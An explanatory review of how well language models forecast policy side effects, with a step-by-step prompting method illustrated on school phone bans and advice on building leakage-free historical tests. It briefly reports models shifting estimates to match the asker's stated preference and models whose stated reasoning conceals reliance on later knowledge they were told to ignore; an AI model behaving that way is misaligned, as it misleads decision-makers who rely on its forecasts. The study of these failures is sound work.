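GPT-6 Astra got about 27 of the 40 questions right, and the average person got 20. That is encouraging, but the questions are far from independent. When Weibo began paying for notes, submissions, contributors and displayed notes all rose, so a forecaster who expected one increase would probably have expected the others. The questions also cover only five policy changes, which are too few to establish how well a model forecasts such changes in general. A pooled forecast from the 12 people might also have scored higher than their average of 20.

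Some of the answers may have been in GPT-6 Astra's training data, because all five policy changes took place before its knowledge cutoff. Fan and colleagues report no check for this. The policies may also have had little effect on some of the recorded outcomes. The April 2024 change was an update to the written description of the rules, and the researchers could not verify when any new practice took effect. The answer key records a fall in submissions after the update, but the fall might have had another cause.

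The payments seem to have had a second-order effect. The number of notes rose, but engagement per note was more than 20% below the projection in days 29 to 90. The extra notes may have been less interesting, or too numerous for readers to keep up with. An official planning such payments would want to be warned of this, but the published scores do not show whether GPT-6 Astra or anyone else predicted it.

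The models were better at predicting the direction of a change than at forecasting how activity would develop. Fan and colleagues also had the models set the assumptions for a simulation of Weibo's users. The simulated daily figures barely followed the real ones, with average correlations between −0.10 and 0.16.

### Picking out the risks

Scores were much higher on a test aimed directly at side effects. Shu (2026), in *Second-Order Policy Effects as State Transitions*, assembled 96 policy cases from fields such as energy, housing and finance. The benchmark covers seven "channels" through which a policy can go wrong: capture (organised groups divert a policy's benefits to themselves), gaming (people exploit loopholes), burden shifting (costs move to people less able to bear them), instability, uncertainty, irreversibility and unfair distribution. Shu's "side-effect simulator" flagged 97.5%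 of the side effects in the answer key (a recall of 0.975).

This is very weak evidence about real outcomes. The answer key is Shu's own coding, and the only second check, on 32 cases, was internal. The simulator is a set of rules applied to risk ratings that someone assigned by hand, not a language model reading about a policy. If the case table gives a rent cap a high rating for burden shifting, the simulator flags burden shifting. A person had already done the hard part before the test began, which was to work out from a description of the rent cap that it would shift burdens.

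A simulator can also get high recall by flagging everything. In a separate audit of the channels, the simulator flagged all seven in every case. Its recall was perfect, but its precision was only 0.424 because an average of about three channels mattered per case. A fixed list of the seven risks would have scored the same. When Shu limited the simulator to the two highest-rated channels, precision rose to 0.786 and recall fell to 0.741.

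One method that Shu compared with the simulator, called "generic LLM critique", had a recall of 0.663. It appears to be another fixed rule applied to the case table, so the figure does not measure what an actual language model would find.

In *PPCR-IM*, Song and Li (2026) tested language models on 1,027 policies from the United States, Japan, Europe and elsewhere. The models had to pick which of 19 indicators, such as employment, debt and social spending, a policy would affect. Annotators had judged which indicators were relevant and recorded which of those the government had emphasised. GPT-5.1 found 85% of the relevant indicators that the government had emphasised, but only 35% of the relevant ones that the government had not.

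The same study suggests that this gap can shrink. Song and Li built a system in which a model first maps a policy's consequences layer by layer, then matches them to the indicators. It found 60% of the relevant indicators that the government had not emphasised. But they don't report what share of the indicators it flagged were relevant, and a system that flagged all 19 every time would have found 100%. The relevant indicators were those the annotators thought a policy would affect, and nobody checked these opinions against what happened.

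To foresee a side effect, an adviser often has to think of people the policy was not aimed at, like the drivers in Toronto. In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could tell which of 12 broad groups an AI policy would affect. Two general-purpose models, used without further training, scored at most 0.43 on F1, a measure that combines recall and precision and has a maximum of 1. A much smaller model they had trained on earlier policies scored 0.62. Both general-purpose models are now old, and many of the answers used for scoring came from automatic labelling rather than measured effects.

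In all these tests of policy risks, the models or rules worked from a fixed list of channels, indicators or groups. *Evaluating Proactive Risk Awareness of Large Language Models* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models warn of ecological harm without being asked to, but its 1,094 questions are about everyday activities rather than policies. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) found that a small model could identify more than half of the loopholes that authorities had later closed in 32 real rule systems, though it may have recalled some of them from its training data. Nobody seems to have published a test in which models name any side effects of a policy, without a fixed list, and their answers are checked against what evaluators later measured.

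## How to ask a model for side effects

There is no test of the open-ended lists of side effects that models produce, so the seven steps below for getting such a list draw on tests of parts of the task, methods that evaluators use without AI, and reasoning about how harm arises.

The example throughout is a ban on phones in schools. According to *Cell Phone Policies in Schools* (Prinstein and Evans, 2026), 35 American states had laws or policies on students' phone use by late 2025, 22 of them adopted that year. The possible side effects listed here were worked out by hand as an illustration, not by a model. Researchers have already published results on such bans, so any list written now has the benefit of hindsight. The example can therefore show how the steps work, but not how well they would have predicted the results.

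### 1. Describe the intervention and the alternative

An effect is a difference between two situations, so the model needs a description of both. "Ban phones in schools" could mean many things. Florida's 2023 law banned phones during lessons, but the large district studied in Figlio and Özek's *The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes* (2025) made students keep their phones silenced and in their bags all day, including at lunch. Staff punished nobody for the first month. From September 4, 2023, they could take a phone away until the end of the day and suspend the student. A model given only the state law would have no basis for predicting a change in suspensions in September.

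Suppose a district plans a similar rule for its 20 middle and high schools. Students must keep their phones in their bags from the first bell to the last. After a month's grace period, teachers confiscate any phone they see, and principals may suspend students who break the rule repeatedly. The district wants to know what will happen over two years.

The description also has to include what would happen without the ban. In this district, each teacher would go on setting the rule. *The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026) reports that most schools that adopted lockable phone pouches had previously had lenient rules of this kind. A school that already collects phones at the door has less to gain from a new ban and would probably have less disruption.

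### 2. List everyone the intervention affects

Asking a model a general question about harm tends to produce the same few answers. For *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) asked GPT-4 ten times for a story about how AI in the news media could affect people's well-being. Nine of the stories dealt with mental harm, two with addiction, two with damage to someone's reputation and none with physical harm.

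The researchers then asked for 50 specific harms by name, using a list from earlier research, and judged that GPT-4 could depict 39 of them adequately. One of the 11 failures was discrimination, possibly because of a content filter. If a model's output leaves out discrimination, the user should therefore ask about it again rather than assume there is no risk.

The same approach works for the groups of people a policy affects. The user lists the groups, asks the model to add to the list, and then asks about each one separately. The phone ban obviously affects students and teachers, but it also affects parents, office staff, students who use a phone to monitor a health condition, and students who have no other device for classwork. Splitting the target group also helps, because a rule can affect students who obey it differently from those who break it.

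### 3. Ask how each group could respond

Second-order effects come from how people respond to an intervention, so the user needs to ask the model about those responses directly. Four questions cover most of them: how could this group adapt to the rule, substitute something else for what it forbids, evade it, or shift the burden to someone else? Applying these questions by hand to the phone ban gives the following list.

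| Who | Possible response | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Students who break the rule | Hide the phone, carry a second one or switch to another device | More suspensions |
| Students who obey it | Spend more time with classmates | More friendships, but also more quarrels |
| Students who are bored in lessons | Use school laptops for games and messages | Little improvement in attention |
| Students who dislike losing control of their phones | Resent the school | Lower well-being, less trust in teachers |
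| Teachers | Spend time enforcing the rule, or enforce it more strictly with some students | Lost lesson time, unequal punishment |
| Students without another device | Do without materials they used to read on a phone | A wider gap between richer and poorer students |
| Parents | Call the school office | More work for staff, slower contact in an emergency |

Some harms do not depend on how people respond to an intervention. Stratil (2024) gives the example of wells in Bangladesh, which reduced deaths from diarrhoea by replacing polluted surface water but exposed an estimated 40 million people to dangerous levels of arsenic in the groundwater. Users therefore also need to ask the model what harm the intervention could do even if everyone used it as planned.

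### 4. Write out how the harm would happen

The items in such a list are only suspicions. Writing out every link between the ban and a harm lets someone who knows the schools see which links are weak. Evaluators often draw a logic model, a diagram of how the work of a program's staff is expected to produce benefits. A "dark logic model" shows how that work could cause harm.

*Communities in charge of alcohol (CICA)*, the plan for a trial of local "alcohol health champions", describes how its researchers built one. They began with a matrix adapted from five categories of harm: direct, psychological, equity, group and social, and opportunity harms (the loss of something better that the money could have bought). They then examined each suspected harm using one of three approaches recommended by Bonell and colleagues: thinking through how people and institutions might interact in unintended ways,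 comparing similar interventions, or consulting people with local knowledge.

The categories help to find gaps in the phone-ban list. For instance, the table lists no direct physical harm, but a student with diabetes might rely on a phone to track blood sugar. The Florida district exempted students with a documented medical need. A language model can help with the first two approaches. The third still requires somebody to talk to teachers and parents, because a model can't account for an earlier crackdown on uniforms that ended in a protest unless someone puts that in the prompt.

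*Predicting What Will Happen When You Intervene* (2017), by the philosopher Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie, offers a way to test each chain. It advises social workers to ask how an intervention works and what else has to be in place for it to work. Cartwright and Hardie call these other conditions support factors. Transport is a support factor for a parenting class, since the class won't help a father who can't get there because the buses have stopped running.

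Harms depend on support factors too. For the ban to raise suspensions most directly, students have to keep using their phones, teachers have to report the students, and principals have to suspend them. If confiscation were the only penalty, the ban couldn't raise suspensions this way, although quarrels between students could still lead to suspensions.

Cartwright and Hardie also describe ways in which an intervention that is capable of working can still go wrong. It may be interrupted, for example if teachers tire of enforcing the ban by November. Other causes may offset it. If the district hands out new laptops in the same year, the distraction could cancel any gain in learning, even though scores would have been lower without the ban. The intervention may also defeat itself by improving an outcome in one way and worsening it in another. The ban might improve learning by removing a distraction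 but reduce it by keeping suspended students out of lessons.

Self-defeat is the most useful of these ideas for finding backfires, because it directs attention to the intervention's aim. The user can ask the model to list every way the ban could lower test scores, and then ask what would have to be true for those effects to outweigh the intended one.

A pre-mortem is a good check on the finished chains. In this exercise, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and each member writes down why. People often find it easier to criticise a plan when asked to assume it has failed. A prompt for the phone ban could state that two years have passed and the district has dropped the ban because it did more harm than good, then ask the model to explain what happened.

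The prompt guarantees a story of failure, so the story is no evidence that the ban will fail. The user can also ask for the reverse story, in which the suspected harm never appeared, and check whether its explanation is any less convincing.

### 5. Look up similar interventions

A convincing causal chain can lead a user to overestimate a harm, and the record of similar cases helps correct this. Cartwright and Hardie cite the standard advice for someone who knows nothing specific about a case, which is to assume it will turn out like the average of similar cases.

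The difficulty is deciding which cases are similar enough to use. Earlier phone bans would have been a reasonable guide to a new ban's effect on test scores. In the summary by Allcott and colleagues, bans raised test scores in England and Rio de Janeiro, made no academic difference in Sweden, and reduced bullying in Spain and Norway. But the summary mentions no findings on suspensions, so these results would have given an official in 2023 no base rate for that harm. Other new school rules that carry a threat of suspension, such as dress codes, would have been a better comparison. Each suspected harm may therefore need its own set of cases, chosen because the harm would arise in the same way.

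The user also has to check what a base rate measures. Cartwright and Hardie quote an estimate that 5% to 10% of patients who receive a "successful" psychological treatment in a trial end it worse off than they began. Some of those patients would have got worse without it, so the treatment may have harmed far fewer.

An average also hides the exceptions that matter most here. Oxman and colleagues mention a trial of Achievement for All, a British school improvement program, that found worse reading results. A user who finds such a case should ask what it had in common with the current plan and which support factors are missing.

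### 6. Turn each suspected harm into a forecast

"The ban may cause discipline problems" is hard to prove wrong. A forecast that someone can check needs an outcome, a date, a probability and an interval. For the phone ban, the request could be:

*From October to May of the first year, how will the number of suspensions per 10,000 students differ from what it would have been without the ban? Give a middle estimate, a range that you expect to contain the true figure 80% of the time, and the probability that the increase is more than 10%.*

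The district should also choose comparison schools beforehand, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the ban. It should ask about the second year separately, because people may get used to the rule. It should also ask about the groups from step 2, since a small average increase could hide a large one for some students.

Suspensions are an imperfect measure of behaviour. Allcott and colleagues point out that closer monitoring can increase recorded incidents even if students behave much as before. A survey question about fights would help separate worse behaviour from stricter recording.

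The chain from step 4 offers one way to estimate the probability. Suppose there is a 90% chance that many students keep using their phones, an 80% chance that teachers then report them, and a 70% chance that principals then suspend enough of them to raise the total by more than 10%. The probability of harm by this route is:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50

If quarrels between students had a separate 20% chance of causing an increase that large, and the two routes were independent, the probability of harm by at least one of them would be:

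1 − (1 − 0.50) × (1 − 0.20) = 0.60

Cartwright and Hardie distrust calculations like this. They argue that people often misunderstand how an intervention works and fail to imagine events that turn out to matter, and that no single probability can sum up these doubts. In the example, the 0.60 leaves out any route nobody has thought of and any missing condition that would block the listed routes. The user can ask for a direct estimate in a separate session and compare it with the calculated one. A large gap suggests that one of the links needs another look.

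### 7. Repeat the questions without revealing a preference

Everything in a conversation can influence the model's next answer, including its own earlier answers. A model that has just written five paragraphs about suspensions is likely to feature them prominently in its forecast. Fresh sessions avoid this, and Barnett and colleagues used one for each pair of stories. When combining results across sessions, it makes sense to keep every distinct side effect but average the estimates of probability and size.

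In He's tests, asking one model the same question repeatedly added little accuracy, so models from other companies are worth asking too. But the models' training data overlap, so agreement among three of them is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent sources.

The prompt should not reveal the answer the asker hopes for. He's models became much less accurate on surprising findings when the prompt contained an invented expert consensus, and a superintendent's enthusiasm for the ban might have a similar effect. It is better to describe two policies, A and B, and ask for the harms of each than to write, "We are excited to launch our phone-free schools program. Are there any risks?"

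A user can easily check whether their preference has influenced the model's answer by making the same request twice, once as a supporter of the ban and once as an opponent. If the model gives the supporter a 20% probability of more suspensions and the opponent 60%, it is adjusting its estimate to the asker's position, and neither figure is very reliable.

By this stage the user may have dozens of possible harms, and choosing among them is a separate problem.

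### How many prompts, and whether to search

Several prompts are better than one for listing harms, judging by what Barnett and colleagues found when they asked for specific harms. Using several seems to matter less for estimating the size of an effect, since Vivalt found that the wording of a forecasting request made little difference. In He's study, though, models did better on surprising findings when the prompt told them to list mechanisms before predicting. A user with limited time should therefore spend most of it on steps 2 to 4 and keep the request for a number simple.

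Another choice is whether to let the model search the web or make it answer "closed-book", from its training alone. No published study seems to compare the two for listing side effects. Search can supply recent studies and local facts that a closed-book answer may lack. But the first few results can dominate the answer, and in tests by Lee and colleagues, showing models a result from another setting made them less accurate when the two settings differed. A sensible order is to collect possible harms closed-book and then search for evidence on each one.

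A model's answer also depends on the quality of its search results. In *Phone-Free Schools and Achievement Growth* (2026), Burland, Carminucci and colleagues estimated that lockable pouches raised learning in maths and reading by 0.0087 SD a year, which they described as one to two weeks of extra teaching. News reports presented this as real progress, as Barshay (2026) complains in *Three studies in a row show teeny-tiny or zero academic gains*. A model that finds only the headlines may overstate the benefit to an official, so the prompt should ask for effect sizes from the studies themselves.

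### Direct forecasts and simulated populations

A user can simulate the people a policy affects and let them respond to one another, instead of asking the model for a direct forecast. Researchers have long built such simulations, called agent-based models, with hand-written rules. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) argues that these rules take so much work to specify that the method suits only well-understood behaviour, and proposes letting a language model make the simulated people's decisions instead.

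*WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets policymakers change a simulated situation as it unfolds, read the reasons behind individual decisions and compare different versions. A district could use something like it to run one version of the phone ban with suspensions and another with confiscation only. This could be a good way to find responses that nobody had listed, though real students might respond differently.

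Most of the evidence for such simulations comes from comparisons with theory. *LLM Economist* (2025) placed 100 simulated people under a simulated tax planner, all run by one small Llama-3 model. The planner's tax rates came close to the best rates according to economic theory, and the simulation produced political behaviour such as a majority exploiting a minority. But the theory is about what taxes should be, so matching it does not show that real taxpayers would behave like the simulated ones.

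Another approach uses equations to calculate a policy's consequences. Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026), in *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, connected a language model to six simulators of whole economies. At each turn the model chooses a policy action and the simulator calculates what happens next, so a policy that sounds reasonable can still score badly. This approach is limited for finding unintended consequences because a simulator can only show effects that someone has built into its equations. For example, a simulated school system with no variable for suspensions would never show an increase in them.

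Simulated people may also get along too well. Le and colleagues cite research in which networks of simulated agents drifted towards consensus when real people would have kept disagreeing. Several of the suspected harms of a phone ban, such as quarrels between students and loss of trust in teachers, are forms of conflict, so a simulation with this fault would tend to understate them.

The simulations of Weibo's users and of the vaccination trials predicted real outcomes poorly. Vivalt's direct forecasts were much more accurate, but they covered different studies and used stronger models. For now, simulations are more useful for suggesting harms than for estimating their size.

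An earlier method used stories in place of simulated populations. Barnett and colleagues had GPT-4 write short stories set in 2029 about the harms of AI in the news media, then rewrite each one as if a European rule on labelling AI-generated content were in force. They had 234 people rate the severity of the harm in both versions on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.66 for the originals and 0.38 points lower for the rewrites.

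The researchers make clear that the ratings describe how people perceived the stories. The stories also relied on a lot of assumptions. In one rewritten version, all the readers paid attention to the label and to a fact-check of a fabricated scandal, but whether readers notice such labels is one of the main things a policymaker would need to know. A story about a phone ban would have the same problem if every student in it handed over their phone. The method is better suited to starting a discussion before experiments or pilots, as Barnett and colleagues recommend.

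### What evaluations of phone bans found

The increase in suspensions is the best-supported item on the hand-made list. Because the Florida ban covered every school in the district, Figlio and Özek compared schools where phone use had been high with schools where it had been low. In the first year, once punishments began, the ban raised suspensions by 12% and in-school suspensions by about 20%. Among Black students, in-school suspensions rose by about 30%, while the researchers found no significant effect for white or Hispanic students. These figures probably understate the effect, because the low-use schools had the ban too.

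Allcott and colleagues found a similar increase of about 16% in the year schools across the country adopted pouches. In both studies the effect mostly faded later, although out-of-school suspensions stayed higher in the Florida district's middle and high schools. The timing in Florida suggests that punishment for using phones caused much of the increase, since suspensions jumped when the grace period ended. If the cause had been quarrels between students who now spent more time talking, suspensions should have risen as soon as the phones went away.

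Allcott and colleagues estimate a drop in well-being of about 0.2 SD in the year of adoption, followed by a gain of 0.16 SD by the second year after it. The hand-made list included the drop but not the recovery. An evaluation that stopped after one year would have found harm, and one that measured only the later years would have missed it. The researchers caution that the schools with several years of data adopted early and may differ from the rest.

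The evidence on learning gives little support to the fear that the ban would backfire. In Florida, test scores rose by about 0.6 percentile points in the second year. Burland and colleagues found a small gain in a sample of 3.3 million students, and Allcott and colleagues found an average effect close to zero. But that average combines a gain of about 0.024 SD in high schools with a loss about half that size in middle schools. Allcott and colleagues suggest that younger students may have found other ways to disrupt lessons, and that middle schools took on the burden of enforcement for a smaller reduction in phone use. Both explanations resemble items on the list, but the researchers call them speculative.

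A user who asks a model only about harms can get as one-sided a picture as someone who asks only about benefits. A search for harms would miss one of the larger effects in Florida, a 5% to 10% drop in unexcused absences. That drop might account for nearly half of the improvement in test scores in middle and high schools. Nationally, however, Allcott and colleagues found almost no change in attendance.

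Other items on the list have only anecdotal support so far. The Center for Digital Thriving's *Behind the Bans* (2026) draws on interviews and focus groups with 61 people aged 14 to 22. They described an "arms race" over enforcement that damaged trust, unequal loss of access to learning tools, and worries about reaching their families in an emergency. They also described a double standard missing from the hand-made list, in which schools restrict phones during the day but people expect students to be reachable almost constantly afterwards. Interviews like these can show that some students have a problem, but not how common it is or how much of it the bans caused.

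Evasion and substitution are also hard to measure. Langreo (2026) reports in *Districts Expand Cellphone Bans to Target AI Smart Glasses. Why It Matters* that some districts have extended their bans to AI smart glasses, which are harder for teachers to spot in use. In *Majority of students report misusing tech during school hours*, Modan (2026) describes a survey report in which the Fordham Institute, an education think tank, calls for stricter bans because many students still use technology to cheat. To find out whether phone bans push students towards laptops, researchers would have to compare laptop use in schools with and without a ban.

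## Building a test from past interventions

Past interventions are the best source of test cases because evaluators have already measured the outcomes. However, the tester has to choose the cases fairly and keep the answers from the AI adviser, which may already have read the results of phone bans or almost any other intervention.

### Choosing the cases

A list of famous failures makes a poor test because, if every case backfired, a forecaster who always answers "it backfired" gets a perfect score. That answer would almost always have been wrong for the crime-prevention programs in Welsh and Rocque's count. The well-known findings that He used, many of them surprising, have a similar flaw.

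The test is fairer if the tester fixes the rule for choosing cases before looking at any results. The tester can take every study in a complete systematic review, or every trial registered in a given year. Laws seldom appear in registries, but the tester can list every state that adopted a certain kind of law and then search for evaluations.

Cases without a public result should stay on the list so that readers can see how many are missing. More than half of the economics hypotheses that Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues followed up had no public result. If disappointing results are less likely to become public, the remaining cases will make interventions look better than they are.

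Writing test questions from later news reports distorts the selection further. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that journalists write about events that happened and rarely about those that didn't. Journalists also largely stop covering a company after it closes, so questions based on later news will seldom include it. A pilot program that an agency quietly cancels would be missing from a test for the same reason.

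A test that keeps the natural proportions would include few harmful cases. At Welsh and Rocque's rate of one study in 26, a tester would need about 520 studies to find 20 with a harmful result. The tester can run the adviser on fewer studies by using all the harmful cases and a random sample of the others, then weighting the sample to represent the full set. Welsh and Rocque's reviews contained 22 studies with a harmful result and 552 without. Suppose the tester keeps the 22 and draws 110 of the 552, or one in five. If the adviser flags 15 of the harmful studies and 10 of the others, it is right in 15 of 25 warnings in the sample, or 60%. But each of the 10 false alarms represents five in the full set, where the adviser would be right in about 15 of 65 warnings, or 23%.

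The cases should also come from several periods. A single event can decide many outcomes, as the pandemic did for school programs in 2020. A forecaster who guesses right about that event will look skilled on all of them. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend testing on several separate periods, each with a new starting date.

### What the adviser may see

The model should get what decision-makers could have read before they acted, such as the text of the bill, the budget, the staff manual and earlier research. Original documents are better than later summaries, because anyone who describes the OxyContin reformulation today is likely to mention heroin. Statistics should also be the versions available at the time, since agencies revise them. Paleka and colleagues give the example of Enron, the American energy company, which drastically changed its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002. Many databases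 no longer show the original figures.

Letting the model search the web with a date limit risks exposing it to later information. Pages change without a new publication date, and today's search engines rank old pages using what people have learned since. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and excluded anything after December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic.

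A fixed archive avoids part of this problem. *Hindcast* (2026) uses monthly snapshots of public posts on the discussion site Reddit, and nobody can alter the snapshots afterwards. Searching the archive improved forecasts only when people had already been discussing whatever later decided the outcome. The tester could build a similar archive for a past intervention from dated reports and journal articles.

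A question's wording can give away the answer even when the documents don't. For example, "How much did heroin deaths change after the reformulation?" points the model to heroin deaths. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers, simple programs that sort text by surface features, could correctly answer over 80% of the yes/no questions in a set other researchers had generated from news articles. A tester can check for such hints by removing the description of the intervention and asking a model to guess the result from what is left. If the model beats the base rate, the questions need rewriting.

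The date of the test can be a hint too. Suppose a tester in 2026 includes the question "Will the state repeal this law before 2035?" only if the answer is already known. The answer must then be yes, because "no" can't be confirmed until 2035. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting benchmark and 10% in another had this flaw. They recommend using a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

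### Telling a model to forget

The easiest defence against leakage is an instruction such as "Answer as if it were 2009." *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested this on three older models. They gave the answer that fitted the pretended date for about 82.5% of simple facts, such as who was president, but for only 19.2% of questions whose answer depended indirectly on a later event. For example, a model told to answer as if it were 2018 should say that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because the pandemic had not yet delayed them to 2021. Forecasting a policy is more like this second kind of question.

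Better prompts help, but not enough. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate the pretended date and then recall a relevant fact from before it. On the indirect questions, this raised GPT-4o's success from 50.5% to 66.4%. Asking it to think step by step lowered its success to 25.1%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up later facts. If so, some of the improvement that He found with step-by-step prompts may have come from better recall of the published findings.

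The most direct evidence comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. They gave nine models more than 470 questions from forecasting tournaments and told them to use only what was known before 2023. The models did much better on questions settled before their knowledge cutoffs than on those settled after, and the instruction removed only 48% of that advantage.

The newer questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. The answers could have been in DeepSeek-V3.2's training data, while GPT-5.1 had an earlier training cutoff. DeepSeek's squared error was 0.136 and GPT-5.1's was 0.204, but GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions whose answers could not have been in either model's training data.

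Reading a model's explanation doesn't reveal whether its forecast drew on knowledge of later events. About 98% of the explanations didn't mention later events, yet the forecasts still benefited from knowledge of them. Models trained specifically to reason had fewer such mentions in their explanations, but their remaining advantage from that knowledge was larger.

In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, by contrast, reasoning models did far better than others on the indirect questions, at 48% to 72%. The two studies measured different things. A model can pass a test with two options by working out what someone without the knowledge would answer, even if the model has that knowledge. Li and colleagues measured whether forecasts became as inaccurate as when the model really doesn't know, which a test on history requires.

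Testers can use a method from *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) to check whether a particular model follows an instruction to ignore anything it learned about later years. Eliseev and Seleznev gave models this instruction and a set of economic statistics, then asked for a forecast. They then changed the date of the forecast to one long after the model's release and left the statistics as they were. A model that followed the instruction should give the same range of forecasts both times, but none of the models they tested did. A model that passed could still be using what it remembers, so the check can show that the instruction failed but not that it worked.

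### Results newer than the model

The strongest defence against memorised answers when testing a current model is to use results that became public after its knowledge cutoff. Vivalt used this design for economics trials.

The stated cutoff is only a rough guide to what is in a model's training data. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for a version of GPT-4o, and the model's usual response to questions about later events was that it had no knowledge of them. When Paleka and colleagues wrote in the prompt that the cutoff was November 2023, the model gave the correct date for a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that month. The answer may have been a guess, since newspapers had reported in October that the meeting was planned. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only results from after the model's release. The tester also has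 to look for conference talks and drafts that revealed the result early.

The main drawback is the small number of cases. Vivalt had only 21 papers for the newest model. If harmful results were as rare there as in crime prevention, about one of those papers would report harm, which is far too few to show whether the model can foresee it. Harms that take decades to appear are also almost impossible to test, because the earlier results have been public for years by the time of a late follow-up.

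The cases can also become unusable over time. *Hindcast* points out that a question that is safe for this year's models may be in the training data of next year's. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026) therefore calls for a new check for each version of a model. It also warns that a drop in accuracy after the training cutoff doesn't prove that the model was relying on memorization before it, because conditions may have changed too.

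### Models trained on old text

Researchers can avoid waiting for outcomes by training a model only on text from before a given year. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several such projects. In 2025, economic historians introduced Ranke-4B, a family of models with training cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Each has 4 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. ChronoGPT has a separate version for each year from 1999 to 2024.

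The training text of some of these models ends before well-known interventions: the 1913 cutoff precedes national Prohibition in the United States, the 1930 cutoff precedes the Cambridge-Somerville study, and the cutoff for ChronoGPT's 2009 version precedes the new OxyContin tablets. If that version warned that the tablets would lead to heroin deaths, it would have to base the warning on what people had written by 2009.

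The largest model of this kind in a June 2026 comparison was Talkie-1930, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe in *Introducing talkie*. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built another, TypewriterLM, and asked five such models about events from 1700 to 2025. The table shows the results under two standards. The relaxed standard required some correct information beyond the wording of the question, and the strict standard also required the right year.

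| Model | Parameters | Text ends | Earlier events recalled (strict–relaxed) | Later events recalled (strict–relaxed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 1930 | 34.5–53.3% | 0.0–0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 6.2–20.3% | 0.1–0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 5.6–13.5% | 0.0–0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.3 billion | 1899 | 0.2–1.2% | 0.0–0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 0.0–0.5% | 0.0% |

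The low figures in the last column don't rule out leaks, because a model that recalls few events from before its cutoff would also recall few later events that had leaked into its training data. Luo and colleagues traced one leak, about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a journal that the archive had dated by its first issue. Levine and colleagues report that Talkie can recall some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. They also used Claude to judge and polish Talkie's conversation, which brought in modern influence.

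Training a modern model further on old books doesn't solve the problem. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) points out that MonadGPT, which was made this way, has no real cutoff because it was first trained on present-day text.

The main limitation of models trained on old text is that they are weak. On easy school science questions, Talkie scored 55.8%, while Qwen3-4B, a modern model less than a third of its size, scored 77.4%. In *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models represent the past, the conversational version of Talkie scored 22.6 on knowledge questions and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. If Talkie fails to foresee a harm, that is little evidence that a current adviser would also fail. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) accordingly treats the accuracy of such models as a conservative lower bound. Levine and colleagues estimate that enough old English text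 exists to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which would still be far behind today's models.

Testing a historical model also answers a different question from testing a modern one. It can show whether a harm was foreseeable from what people had written at the time. A modern adviser has been trained on decades of later research on how such programs go wrong, and an official who consults it about a new program will want it to use that research.

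### Disguised and altered cases

The tester can also disguise an old case by changing its names, places and dates. This takes little effort and works with any model, but the details that identify a case are often the ones a forecaster needs. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a firm that announces 10,000 layoffs. This is a bad sign at a failing shop chain but may be a good one at a profitable technology company. The two announcements read the same once the name and number are removed.

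Wu and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o-mini with transcripts of companies' calls with investors from after its training cutoff. The model predicted cuts in credit ratings better from the original transcripts than from disguised ones. Because its training data didn't include the later events, the drop in accuracy must have come from the information lost in disguising the transcripts. A tester who sees accuracy fall after disguising a case therefore can't assume that the model had relied on memory of the outcome.

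Disguising a case also fails to hide it from a model. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes research by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, who found that models could often repeat past economic figures almost exactly, even when the text was masked or the models were told to respect a cutoff date. An intervention as unusual as having prisoners serving life sentences frighten teenagers would be recognisable under any name.

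A small effect from disguising a case is also hard to interpret. In *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), rewording or anonymising two psychology studies changed models' scores for how well they imitated the participants by at most 5.2 points. The models may not have relied on memory, or they may have recognised the studies despite the changes.

A tester can learn more by changing a fact that should change the answer than by disguising the case. For instance, the altered case could say that Toronto's countdown displays had hoods that hid them from drivers. If drivers caused the extra crashes by speeding up to beat the light, the increase should disappear. A model that still predicts more crashes may be repeating the published result.

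Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, used a related method on a classic conformity experiment, in which people give an obviously wrong answer because everyone before them did. Bose named the experiment in the prompt and told the models to be agreeable. Llama 3.3 70B conformed 46% of the time on the textbook version, which asks about the length of lines, but only 4% of the time when invented symbols replaced the lines. This suggests that the model had been reproducing a known experiment. The rate for gpt-oss-120B fell only from 97% to 86%.

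Nobody has measured the true result of an altered case, since no city has run that version. Such a case can show whether a model follows the mechanism, but not whether its forecast is accurate.

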